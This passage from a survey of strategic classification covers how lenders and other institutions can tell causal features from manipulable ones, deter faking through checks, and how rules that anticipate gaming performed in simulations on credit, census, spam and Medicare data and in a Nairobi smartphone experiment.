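Before a lender can drop its manipulable features or give them less weight, it has to know which ones they are. It can't tell from its records of past customers alone, because these show which features go with repayment but not how repayment would change if someone changed a feature. Even a feature that people could easily fake may be safe to use if the lender checks it.

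### Two diagrams behind the same data

Suppose a software company screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, meaning code they have written for public projects. Applicants who contribute more tend to be better engineers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that two different causal diagrams could explain this:

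contributions → skill

skill → contributions

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the first diagram, people become better engineers by writing public code. In the second, people who are already good engineers write more of it.

Suppose both quantities follow a bell curve, we measure each in standard deviations, and their correlation is 0.6. Either diagram can produce exactly these data. But if an applicant raises her contributions by 1 to impress the company, her skill rises by 0.6 on average under the first diagram and stays the same under the second. Contributions are therefore a causal feature, and so improvable, under the first diagram, but non-causal under the second, where she is gaming. More data of the same kind would not help the company tell which diagram is right.

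Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

Miller and colleagues say that a rule f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. The sign is hard to judge by intuition. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, although it sounds as if it would.

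### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram. Suppose we know that two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but not which causes which. We ask the designer for a rule that improves B when changing A takes no effort and changing anything else takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If A causes B, such a rule exists and the designer will find it. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the designer will report that no such rule exists. We learn the direction of the arrow either way, and we can repeat the test for every link in the diagram.

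The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first raises the second on average. Since past data alone generally can't reveal the direction of every causal relationship, they aren't enough to design good incentives either. The designer can still succeed, but only by getting causal knowledge from another source, so Miller and colleagues stress that this is not a hardness result in the usual sense.

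The same goes for some assumptions about costs. For their result on social burden, Milli and colleagues assumed that it costs people more to look more likely to repay and nothing to look less likely. When features can affect outcomes, the matching assumption is that a change has a cost only if it improves the outcome. In a linear model, a lender that knew these costs could work out which features are causal from the cost of raising or lowering each one by one unit.

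Knowing the causes is still not enough, because people choose how to raise a feature. Consider the diagram

study → knowledge → exam mark.

The mark is non-causal, since altering it on paper teaches nobody anything. But a rule that uses only the mark can still get people to study if studying makes a higher mark easier to reach. Miller and colleagues work through a diagram of this shape with a cost of ½aᵀCa, where a lists the changes in the first and last variables. If each extra point on the mark is worth 1 and

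C = [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]],

everyone raises study by 0.5 and the mark by 1.25, and knowledge rises by 0.5. If the −0.5 were +0.5, they would study less and knowledge would fall by 0.5. This is the kind of interaction between improvable and manipulable features that the corrected version of Chen and colleagues' proposition had to exclude.

Chen and colleagues treat features with unknown effects as manipulable. This guards against gaming, but a lender that does the same may drop an improvable feature and lose the improvement that using it would have encouraged.

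### Learning causes from the people who respond

A lender can get evidence missing from its records by publishing a rule and watching what happens to the people who respond. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that students do better if they had good school grades, and also if their parents drove an expensive car to the visit day. If the university rewards grades, applicants work harder at school and then do better at university, so grades keep their weight in its formula. If it rewards cars, families rent them, the cars stop predicting success, and the university reduces their weight when it next fits the formula.

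Suppose two features are always equal in past data, and the outcome equals the first. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. The lender publishes 0.3 and 0.7, and everyone raises the second feature by 1. Scores rise by 0.7 and outcomes don't change. The only weights that fit the old and new data together are 1 and 0.

The lender needs the old data for this comparison because a model fit to the new data alone could keep the old weights and change only the intercept, as in the last section.

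In Bechavod and colleagues' model, changing a feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit. Each person has limited effort and puts it all into the feature that raises her score most per unit of effort. The lender periodically refits its rule to all the data it has seen. Its estimates become accurate for features that enough people have changed, but it learns nothing reliable about a feature nobody has changed, so it can keep favoring the wrong feature indefinitely. Suppose there are two features that take the same effort to change, the second affects the outcome twice as much as the first, and everyone starts with zero on both. If the lender's initial rule favors the first feature, everyone raises only that one. The new data then contain no information about the second feature's effect, and a lender that gives it a weight of zero for lack of evidence will never discover that effect.

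Bechavod and colleagues address this by putting a large weight on untested features until people have changed each of them. Meanwhile, the lender rewards people for changes that may be useless. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also learns from changes to the rule. It uses them as instruments, which are outside influences that affect the outcome only by changing people's features.

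All of this depends on people actually changing their features. If applicants only overstate their income, repayment doesn't rise, and the lender may conclude that income has no effect on repayment when a real raise would have increased it.

### Predicting, improving and estimating

When features can affect outcomes, a lender has to anticipate that people will change their features in response to the rule, and that those changes will then alter outcomes (*Causal Strategic Classification*, 2023). How the lender should handle this depends on its aim. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) distinguish three aims: predicting outcomes accurately after people respond, getting people to improve their outcomes, and estimating how much each feature affects the outcome. They show that one rule may not be able to serve all three.

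For example, suppose repayment is the sum of income, qualifications and carefulness, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The lender can't see carefulness, but before anyone responds, the neatness of the application form matches it exactly. Making the form neater doesn't make anyone more careful. As in the last section, people change a feature by its ease times its weight. The ease is 1 for income and neatness, and 0.25 for qualifications.

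| Aim | Weight on income | Weight on qualifications | Weight on neatness | Average improvement in repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict repayment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Match the causal effects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Improve repayment | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.03 |

A lender could raise repayment without limit by scaling up every weight, so Shavit and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights. For the last column, I scaled each row so that its squared weights sum to 1.

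A lender that wants accurate predictions should keep neatness, the manipulable feature. Everyone makes their form neater by 1, so the lender subtracts 1 from every score and predicts perfectly. Without neatness, it would know nothing about carefulness, and its mean squared error would be 1. A lender that wants people to improve should drop neatness. It should also put much less weight on qualifications than their effect on repayment would suggest, because qualifications are hard for people to change.

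The lender can find the weights in the last row without knowing any causes in advance. In Shavit and colleagues' method, it publishes a separate rule for each feature, each to a different part of the population, and measures the outcomes. Here, rewarding only income would raise average repayment by 1, rewarding only qualifications would raise it by 0.25, and rewarding only neatness would not change it. The best weights are proportional to these effects. Because the lender runs experiments instead of relying on past data, it avoids the obstacle that Miller and colleagues found. But it has to make real decisions with deliberately lopsided rules, and loans can take years to repay.

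Such an experiment measures the effect of whatever people do to raise a feature. For example, many car insurers charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. The certificate doesn't prevent accidents, but if people get it by taking the course and the course makes them safer, the discount reduces accidents and the certificate still predicts them. Estimating the causes themselves is harder. Shavit and colleagues' method for doing this requires every feature that affects the outcome to be visible, so it doesn't work for the example in the table.

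### Rules that use only causal features

A lender that has identified the causal features could restrict its rule to them. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, analyze what it would gain and lose by doing so. In their lending example, income affects repayment, while education only predicts it, because family background influences both:

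income → repayment ← family background → education

The lender sees income and education but not family background.

The first result covers cases in which family background matters only within a limited range of incomes. Suppose that, on some scale, people from well-off families repay if their income is at least 0, and everyone else repays if it is at least 2. Raising income costs 1 per unit, and acceptance is worth 2. If the lender requires an income of 2, everyone between 0 and 2 raises their income to 2 and then repays, whatever their background. Nobody below 0 responds, and none of them would have repaid, so the lender makes no mistakes.

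The same cutoff corrected for gaming in an earlier section, but it is now more robust. If acceptance becomes worth 3, people with incomes between −1 and 0 also raise their income to 2, and they repay too. With a manipulable feature, the same increase would have let in defaulters. If acceptance is worth only 1, however, the lender wrongly refuses people from well-off families with incomes between 0 and 1.

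Góis and colleagues prove that an error-free rule of this kind exists when the ambiguous range is bounded and acceptance is valuable enough for people to leave that range. In their simulations, as acceptance became more valuable, the best linear rule put less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. Few loan applicants can raise their income at will, for example, and Góis and colleagues acknowledge that assuming people can improve this much is a limitation.

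Their second result allows family background to matter at every income. No rule can then be perfect, and they look at rules fitted before anyone responds. They measure a rule's loss by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. If the rule uses only causal features, its loss after people respond is at most

H(U) + H(Y|X),

where H measures uncertainty, U is the hidden background, Y is the outcome and X stands for the features. If the rule also uses non-causal features, no such limit exists, because people can change those features until the rule is confidently wrong.

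This protection means losing whatever education would have revealed about family background. The loss of information is at most H(U), which for two equally common backgrounds is one bit per person, the information in a coin toss. So the theorem limits the damage in the worst case, but it doesn't show that the causal rule usually predicts better. If few people change their education to get a loan, a rule that uses education may well have the lower prediction loss.

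The diagram also has no arrow from family background to income, and the assumption that background doesn't affect income seems doubtful. If wealthy families also help their children get better-paid jobs, income is partly a proxy for background, and its past relation to repayment will not hold for people who raise their income in response to the rule.

Góis and colleagues also ask whether borrowers benefit when a lender starts anticipating their responses. If borrowers care only about being accepted, they lose on average, because the lender becomes more demanding. But a borrower who gets a home loan by gaming may later default and lose the home. If that loss is large enough, borrowers are better off under the stricter rule, because some improve instead of gaming and others avoid a loan they could not have repaid.

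### Checking what people claim

So far the lender has not checked whether any feature is accurate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets it check some of them. The lender chooses a penalty and, for each feature j that people can fake, a probability p_j of detecting a fake. Δ is how much better off an applicant is when accepted than when caught, so it includes the loss of the loan as well as any punishment.

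In one example, an applicant is 1 point short of acceptance. Being accepted is worth 1 to her and being caught is worth −1, so the difference, Δ, is 2. She can earn or fake a higher income, earn a credential that nobody can forge, or overstate her assets. Every feature has weight 1, and the table shows the cost to her of gaining the point each way, including the expected loss from being caught.

| Way to gain the point | No checks | 5% detection | 40% detection |
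|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake a higher income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

She still overstates her assets when the detection rate is 5%, but at 40% she earns the credential instead, even though the cost of faking and the weights are the same.

In general, if her shortfall is g and faking feature j costs c_j per unit, gaming through that feature costs her

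g·c_j/w_j + p_jΔ.

She doesn't game a feature if the expected cost of doing so is at least the cost of her best honest alternative or the value of acceptance, whichever is less. For the assets, detection has to add 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the cost of gaming, so a detection rate of 20% is enough. If every way to improve cost her more than acceptance is worth, detection would have to add 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which requires a rate of 40%, and she would then give up instead of improving.

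Checks therefore let a lender safely give more weight to a manipulable feature when prices are fixed. For this applicant, the highest safe weight on assets is 0.33 without checks, 0.5 with a detection rate of 10%, and 1 with a rate of 20%. At 30%, the expected loss from being caught equals the cost of the credential, so any weight is safe.

Checks also change Chen and colleagues' result for squared costs, in which people exploit even a tiny weight because a small enough change costs almost nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the chance of detection depends on which features a person fakes and not on how much, so even the smallest fake carries the full risk. In the earlier worked example, a person with a shortfall of 2 could pass at a cost of 2.00 by improvement alone, or 1.95 by combining improvement with a little gaming of a feature with weight 0.1. An expected loss of 0.05 from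 being caught would therefore stop her from gaming. If the feature had weight 1, stopping her would take an expected loss of about 1.18.

### Deciding what to check

Inspections cost money, so a lender has to decide which features to check and how often. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if each applicant is tempted to game only one feature, then under certain conditions on how the temptation varies, the lender should spend its next euro where it deters the group most valuable to deter. Some gaming may remain, because deterring the last few people can cost more than their gaming does. If applicants have several ways to game but the lender can check only a few features, the lender can still find the exact best plan. The computation time grows moderately with the number of types of applicant but very steeply with the number of features.

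With many features, choosing which ones to inspect becomes NP-hard if people have overlapping ways to game and the lender has a fixed inspection budget. Someone who can fake either her income or her assets stops gaming only when the lender checks both often enough. We can draw each feature as a dot and each applicant as a line between the two features she could fake. If the lender can afford to check k features often enough to stop gaming, it has to find the k dots with the most lines between them. This is the densest k-subgraph problem, which is NP-hard.

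If the lender instead pays for each inspection and has no fixed limit, it can find the best plan efficiently even when people's options overlap. This is because checking income becomes more worthwhile when the lender also checks assets, which known algorithms can exploit. The argument holds when the lender counts only the people it deters, but not when it also values catching those who game anyway.

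### Honest people who fail the check

Checks also flag honest people, so more checking is not always better. Suppose half of the applicants would repay and qualify honestly, while the other half would default and can qualify only by faking a feature at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is again worth 1 and Δ is 2. A lender that catches fakers with probability p also wrongly flags honest applicants with probability 0.1p.

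| Detection rate | Do people fake? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 50% |
| Just under 40% | Yes | 68% |
| 40% | No | 98% |
| 100% | No | 95% |

At 40% the last faker gives up, and any further checking only harms honest applicants.

A lender can also get the same deterrence from different combinations of detection and penalty, because applicants respond only to the product pΔ. A detection rate of 20% with Δ = 2 deters as much as a rate of 5% with Δ = 8. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a private firm prefers the harshest penalty allowed, since this saves on inspections and the firm doesn't bear the harm to people it wrongly accuses. A planner who counts that harm would choose a milder penalty and inspect more. If the harm grows with the square of Δ, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting it is to game, so the planner should respond to greater temptation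 by inspecting more.

They conclude that how easily people can game a feature depends as much on how the institution checks it as on what the feature is. Two institutions could apply the same rule to people with the same costs, and one could see gaming while the other sees improvement, because only the second checks often enough. The cost of faking alone could not explain the difference.

This is convincing for false claims, but much gaming involves no lie. An inspector would find nothing wrong when a customer types her name in capitals or a family rents an expensive car to arrive in on the visit day. The lender can then only give such features less weight or keep people from learning that they count.

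### Hiding the rule

Hiding the current rule can backfire if people guess it from earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a lender that sees applicants one at a time and updates its rule as it learns. Applicants can't see the current rule but know all the previous ones, just as students know the past cutoffs that universities publish. Each applicant responds to a weighted average of the past rules. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

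Shao and colleagues compare the maximum number of mistakes a lender could make under this kind of secrecy with the maximum if it announced each rule. Secrecy multiplies the maximum by about 1/(1 − γ) in some cases, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and by about k in others, where k is the largest number of different original feature sets that people can make look the same.

The first factor comes from people's memory of old rules. Suppose a lender has long accepted one certificate and discovers it should accept another instead. Good applicants who could present either one keep presenting the old one, and the lender refuses them. If γ is 0.9, it takes about seven applicants for the new rule to outweigh the old ones in the average, and if γ is 0.99, it takes about 69.

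The second factor arises because people who don't know the rule may change their features even when it can't help them. Suppose three kinds of applicant can all make themselves look like a fourth, only one of the three would repay, and the lender currently refuses everybody. If applicants know that everybody is refused, they have no reason to change anything, so when the lender discovers it has refused a good applicant, it can see which kind she was. If they don't know, all three kinds may make themselves look like the fourth, and the lender can't tell which kind it should have accepted.

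These are worst cases for a lender that never randomizes, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people had adapted to it. More importantly, applicants here know every past rule exactly. The German furniture shop had never published its weights, so its customers had no old rule to respond to. Shao and colleagues' result is a warning to institutions whose past rules are public, and has little bearing on one that has kept its formula secret from the start.

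Hidden checks have a similar weakness, because applicants respond to the detection rate they expect. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that a lender therefore gets less deterrence for its money if people underestimate how often it checks. Even when keeping the rule secret works, applicants who don't know that a driving course or a credential counts have less reason to get one.

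## Tests on datasets with simulated gaming

Researchers rarely have records of the same people before and after a rule became public, so most of them simulate the response. They fit a rule to real or invented records, assume a manipulation cost, compute each person's best response and count the rule's errors again. Such a test measures how many errors gaming would add if people behaved as modelled, but it can't show that they do, because nobody in the data was responding to the rule.

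### Four rules on four datasets

Chen and colleagues used four public datasets. Credit has 20,000 records for predicting whether people repay their credit card debt, and German has 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad credit risks. Adult uses census data on 48,842 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Spambase has 4,601 emails for predicting whether an email is spam. The figures below come from the June 2021 preprint.

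They compared four linear rules:

- The ordinary rule uses every feature and ignores gaming.
- The reduced rule leaves out the manipulable features.
- The anticipating rule expects people to change any feature they can, whether manipulable or improvable.
- The improvement rule, which is Chen and colleagues' own, expects gaming and also tries to let people pass by improving alone.

The cost matrix has the same entries as in the worked example after the proof, 1 for improvable features and 0.2 for manipulable ones. Chen and colleagues used these numbers for every dataset, so changing a feature of an email costs as much per unit as changing the length of a loan.

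The post-response error is the error when everyone who can pass by changing manipulable features does so, nobody improves, and true outcomes stay the same. Chen and colleagues call this the worst case. They split each dataset into five parts and tested each rule on each part after fitting it to the other four. Each cell below gives the average test error, then the average post-response error with its standard deviation across the five parts, all in percent.

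| Dataset | Ordinary rule | Reduced rule | Anticipating rule | Improvement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 29.52 → 34.69 ± 3.23 | 29.66 → 29.66 ± 0.40 | 29.86 → 36.85 ± 1.59 | 29.60 → 29.41 ± 0.39 |
| Adult | 23.05 → 49.15 ± 7.36 | 33.55 → 33.55 ± 0.73 | 24.94 → 28.62 ± 1.39 | 27.22 → 28.98 ± 0.68 |
| German | 30.85 → 39.30 ± 4.74 | 36.10 → 36.10 ± 1.97 | 33.25 → 37.10 ± 3.70 | 34.70 → 34.15 ± 2.64 |
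| Spambase | 7.11 → 38.88 ± 11.37 | 10.18 → 10.18 ± 0.45 | 11.52 → 16.07 ± 2.12 | 14.37 → 14.70 ± 0.46 |

The reduced rule's error is the same before and after people respond to it, because they gain nothing by gaming it. It does better than the ordinary rule on all four datasets. On Spambase it has the lowest post-response error of any rule, and on Credit it nearly ties with the improvement rule. But on Adult it makes about five more mistakes per hundred people than the anticipating rule, and on German it makes about two more than the improvement rule.

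The German result is weak evidence. Each test set has 200 applicants, so a difference of two percentage points is four people, and that difference is no larger than the standard deviations. The gap on Credit is also small enough to be noise. On Adult and Spambase, the gaps are several times larger than the standard deviations of the rules being compared.

On the Credit and German datasets, the improvement rule makes slightly fewer mistakes after people game it than before. This can happen when the rule had wrongly refused enough of the people who game their way in.

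Chen and colleagues also report an improvement rate, the share of people with a bad outcome whom the rule would accept if they changed only improvable features. Their rule has the highest rate on Credit (56%), German (53%) and Spambase (40%). On Adult, the reduced rule has a higher rate than theirs (62% versus 52%), but its standard deviation is 19 points. The measure makes lenient rules look better than they are because its formula, as written, includes people whom the rule wrongly accepts before they change anything.

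### A correction missing from the comparison

On Spambase, the reduced rule has an error of 10.18%, compared with 16.07% for the rule that anticipates gaming and 14.70% for the improvement rule. This is odd because dropping a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so with ideal training the anticipating rule should do at least as well as the reduced rule, apart from chance differences between samples.

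The improvement rule and the anticipating rule were both trained for aims other than minimizing post-response error. The improvement rule is less accurate by design so that more people can pass by improving, and Chen and colleagues found that giving this aim more weight generally raised the post-response error. The anticipating rule is designed for people who change every feature they can, whereas the post-response error counts only changes to manipulable features. This mismatch may also explain why the anticipating rule did worse than the ordinary rule on Credit. The reduced rule's better result on Spambase therefore reflects how Chen and colleagues trained the competing rules more than it shows how best to use manipulable features.

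The ordinary rule with a raised cutoff would have done better. Here people change only manipulable features, so the cutoff must rise by 2√Ω_M, where Ω_M is the part of Ω that comes from those features. The post-response error would then equal the ordinary rule's test error. This is 7.11% on Spambase, 23.05% on Adult and 30.85% on German, each lower than any post-response error in the table for that dataset. On Credit it is 29.52%, about 0.1 percentage points above the lowest.

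The same correction works under fixed prices. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that raising the cutoff by the value of acceptance times the highest ratio of weight to price produces the same decisions the original rule would make on unchanged features.

This correction requires costs to be known and equal, as they are in the simulation. A real lender that misjudged the costs would set the wrong cutoff, whereas the reduced rule doesn't depend on them.

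### Features in the wrong category

Chen and colleagues also created an artificial dataset with known causal relationships. It has two improvable features linked to the real causes of the outcome and two manipulable features that only correlate with the outcome. They then put one feature in the wrong category and repeated the comparison.

| Categories | Reduced rule, test → post-response error | Improvement rule, post-response error | Ordinary rule, post-response error |
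|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 28.00 → 35.15 | 20.61 | 35.79 |
| One manipulable feature treated as improvable | 10.52 → 10.53 | 25.30 | 37.37 |
| One improvable feature treated as manipulable | 35.77 → 41.51 | 23.58 | 12.37 |

The reduced rule is very sensitive to these labels because they determine which features it may use. Its test error falls by more than 17 points when it wrongly keeps a manipulable feature, since that feature predicts well, and rises by almost 8 points when it wrongly discards an improvable one.

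The post-response figures are harder to trust. The ordinary rule uses every feature regardless of category, so a mistaken label can't change how Chen and colleagues fit it. Yet its post-response error drops from about 36% to 12% when one improvable feature gets the wrong label. The simulated people seem to have acted on the mistaken labels too, gaming the features the designer had labeled manipulable.

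If so, the 10.53% in the second row is far too optimistic. The reduced rule puts weight on a feature that people can game, and by the corrected proposition everyone in the response range would game it. The simulation probably didn't count this gaming. The test errors don't have this problem, because they involve no response.

Real datasets don't come with correct labels for which features are manipulable. In the German credit dataset, Chen and colleagues treat the amount, length and purpose of the loan as manipulable, along with whether the applicant has a telephone. Dropping these features raises the test error from 30.85% to 36.10%. But a smaller loan may well be easier to repay. If so, the loan amount is partly improvable, and the reduced rule gives up accuracy to prevent a change the lender would welcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* objects that sorting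 features in advance requires domain knowledge that is "often unavailable in practice".

### A simulated Medicare formula

Kaur and colleagues tested their method, which chooses features and a ridge penalty together, on a simulation of Medicare Advantage, the American program in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. The features are recorded diagnoses. Insurers can raise their payments by upcoding, which means reporting more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than a patient's care warrants.

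The simulation has 5,000 patients. A software package generated their diagnoses from a national survey in which people reported their own illnesses, so insurers had no influence on the answers. The payment formula has 115 diagnosis groups, but only 30 occur in the simulated data, partly because privacy restrictions on the survey exclude rare combinations of illnesses. The average patient has 1.5 of these diagnoses, and nobody has more than five.

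Kaur and colleagues compared several ways to set the formula:

- ridge on all 30 groups
- ridge after dropping the ten kinds of diagnosis that insurers code most intensely, as a health policy study had recommended
- ridge on the groups that predict best, or on those that are hardest to game
- their own choice of 25 groups, with and without a penalty

With the penalty, the 25-group design had a mean squared error after the response about 40% lower than ridge on all 30 groups, and it also beat the other options. Six of the ten intensely coded diagnoses occur in the data, and the design keeps all six, so none of the five groups it drops is among the ten. A 20-group design that drops some of the six had the lowest error, but the difference was negligible.

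All of these results assume the model being tested. Kaur and colleagues generated each patient's outcome by adding noise to what the government's published weights predict, so the features have exactly the effects that a linear rule assumes. They computed the response from their own formula, which adds the same amount to every patient's record, although a real diagnosis is either recorded or not. They also created more realistic upcoded records, in which the number of patients with a diagnosis rises as it has under private insurers, but they used these only to calibrate and check the size of the shifts, not to compute the error figures.

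They also chose the features and penalty with the same formula they used to score the result, and they held back no data for testing. A joint search over features and penalties includes all the competing rules among its options, so under these conditions a search that works can't score worse than they do. The comparison therefore mainly shows how large the gain is, not which approach is better. The gain also depends on keeping the intercept fixed, because changing it would remove the whole rise in scores while keeping all 30 groups.

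Finally, the case for keeping the intensely coded diagnoses depends on how easy they are to game, which nobody has measured directly. Kaur and colleagues gave every diagnosis group a starting ease-of-gaming value of 0.03. They added up to 1 for the intensely coded groups, depending on how much each contributes to the gap in risk scores between private and traditional Medicare. They then cut these additions to a quarter of their size, which lowered the highest possible value from 1.03 to 0.28, before an allowance for related diagnoses and an overall scaling.

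They explain that using the uncut values would have mechanically favored dropping these diagnoses, and they call the result a proxy rather than an estimate. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means the simulation can show only that keeping heavily gamed diagnoses is sometimes best, not that Medicare should keep these six.

### What simulated people do

A simulated person knows the whole rule and makes any change that leaves them better off, including some that no real person could make. In one response that Chen and colleagues computed for the Credit data, a rejected person lowers her level of education to get accepted. Chen and colleagues then penalized rules that reward impossible changes. Under the new rule, she clears an overdue month instead.

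The amount of simulated gaming also depends on the form of the cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes fixed prices instead of squared costs, and the same records and weights could produce heavy gaming under one assumption and none under the other.

The researcher also has to decide whether changing a person's features changes her outcome. Chen and colleagues' worst case holds outcomes fixed. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes instead that a person who changes her features becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had the new ones. Under that assumption, a customer of the German furniture shop who started typing in capitals would become as reliable as customers who had always done so. This is hard to believe for letter case but more plausible for training or savings.

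For a single feature that always raises the chance of success, the paper proves that the best cutoff under this assumption is no lower than the best cutoff with no response and no higher than the best cutoff with fixed outcomes. A lender could therefore get three different recommended cutoffs from the same records, depending on which assumption it made.

### When dropping features pays

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues compare their results with the other's, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation. For each of Chen and colleagues' datasets, the next table shows how many percentage points each choice adds to the ordinary rule's test error after people respond.

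| Dataset | Ignoring gaming | Dropping manipulable features | Better of the other two rules | Share who must game before dropping beats ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5.17 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 3% |
| Spambase | 31.77 | 3.07 | 7.59 | 10% |
| Adult | 26.10 | 10.50 | 5.57 | 40% |
| German | 8.45 | 5.25 | 3.30 | 62% |

Whether a lender should drop the manipulable features depends more on how well the remaining features predict than on how much damage gaming does. Gaming ruins the ordinary rule on both Spambase and Adult, yet dropping the manipulable features gives the lowest error on Spambase and does clearly worse than the best alternative on Adult. The remaining features predict almost as well alone on Spambase, but on Adult a rule that uses only them makes 10.5 more mistakes per hundred people.

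In both simulations, a lender that can correct its cutoff or intercept instead would have little reason to drop any features. If it can't, the Medicare simulation suggests that dropping some features helps, though not necessarily the ones that people game most.

A lender can measure the loss from dropping features by refitting its rule without them and comparing test errors, which requires no theory of behavior. The benefit depends on how many people would game. The last column of the table assumes that a random share of those who would gain from gaming actually do it, so the damage grows in proportion to that share. On Credit, dropping the features adds little error if nobody games, and it reduces error if even 3% of these people do. On Adult, the lender should drop the features if half of these people would game, but keep them if only a third would, even if its only alternative to dropping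 them is to ignore gaming. The lender can't learn from a simulation which of these shares is more realistic.

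## Experiments in which people could game the rule

To learn how many people would game a rule, and whether they would bother with a feature that carries little weight, researchers must publish a rule, let people profit from gaming it and record what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They believe this was the first time a rule designed to anticipate gaming was tested on people who stood to gain from gaming it.

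### An app that paid for phone habits

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders grant small loans by phone based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to a predicted personal characteristic, such as income.

Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of calls, texts, battery use and so on. Each week it offered every participant a new "challenge" worth up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10. There were three kinds:

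- In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's normal habits.
- A simple challenge paid for one behavior at a random rate, such as 12 shillings for every call received.
- A complex challenge applied a linear rule with up to three features. One offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

In the complex challenges, some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the weights and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The rules predicted characteristics recorded earlier, which nobody could change by making more calls, so any change in behavior that raised a payment was gaming.

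These rules set an amount and had no cutoff, whereas Chen and colleagues' proposition covers yes-or-no decisions. In both cases, people with quadratic costs of changing a feature should respond to any weight above zero on that feature.

### Which habits people changed

Björkegren and colleagues assume quadratic costs, as Kaur and colleagues do. So if the app pays a participant w per unit of a behavior, the participant does best to change that behavior by w/c, where c is its entry in the cost matrix. They could therefore estimate c by comparing how people behaved at different randomly assigned pay rates. The last column below is calculated from their estimates.

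| Behavior | Estimated c, in cents | Weekly change if each unit pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | none |

Texting was the easiest behavior to change, and calling was harder. People barely changed the average length of their calls or how much their texting varied from day to day. The enormous estimated cost of changing call length shouldn't be taken literally, because the estimation method pushes the cost towards infinity when people respond little. Some of the best predictors, such as the phone's average battery level, were also easy to change.

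The individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, paying one cent more per text raised the number sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. The paper reports such effects for five behaviors, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level, but the effects for all the behaviors are jointly significant (p < 0.001).

Paying for one behavior sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. But only 5.4% of these cross-effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero. The data therefore provide little evidence about the interactions between features that complicated the corrected proposition.

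Gaming the rule was also twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for those at the 10th.

### A rule that allows for gaming

The ordinary rule in the experiment was a LASSO regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. The researchers fitted it to the control weeks, as if nobody would respond. For the robust rule, they chose the intercept b and weights w that minimize the average of

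[y − b − wᵀ(x + H⁻¹w)]²,

plus the same penalty. Here y is the right payment, x is a participant's normal behavior and H is the cost matrix, which now differs between people. Since the researchers couldn't observe each person's gaming ability fully, they averaged over random draws from its estimated distribution.

These are the two rules for income.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
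| Starting payment, in cents | 301 | 305 |
| Per call made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Per text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Per text received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Per evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule drops texts received but keeps texts sent, the easiest behavior to change, at about a quarter of their original weight. It also adds evening texts, which are only slightly harder to game.

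### How the two rules performed

The errors below come from an updated appendix to the paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). They are root mean squared differences, in dollars, between what participants should have received and what the rule paid them. Each figure is an average over eight characteristics, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
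| Control weeks | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.73 (0.02) |
| Participants could not see the rule | 3.78 (0.09) | 3.71 (0.06) |
| Participants could see the rule | 4.64 (0.16) | 4.13 (0.10) |
| Model's prediction if they could see it | 7.81 (0.22) | 4.03 (0.03) |

When people could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). The figure for each rule comes from about 1,250 to 1,300 person-weeks (one person taking part for one week). For income alone, the robust rule was 5% better, but with fewer than 100 person-weeks per rule, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

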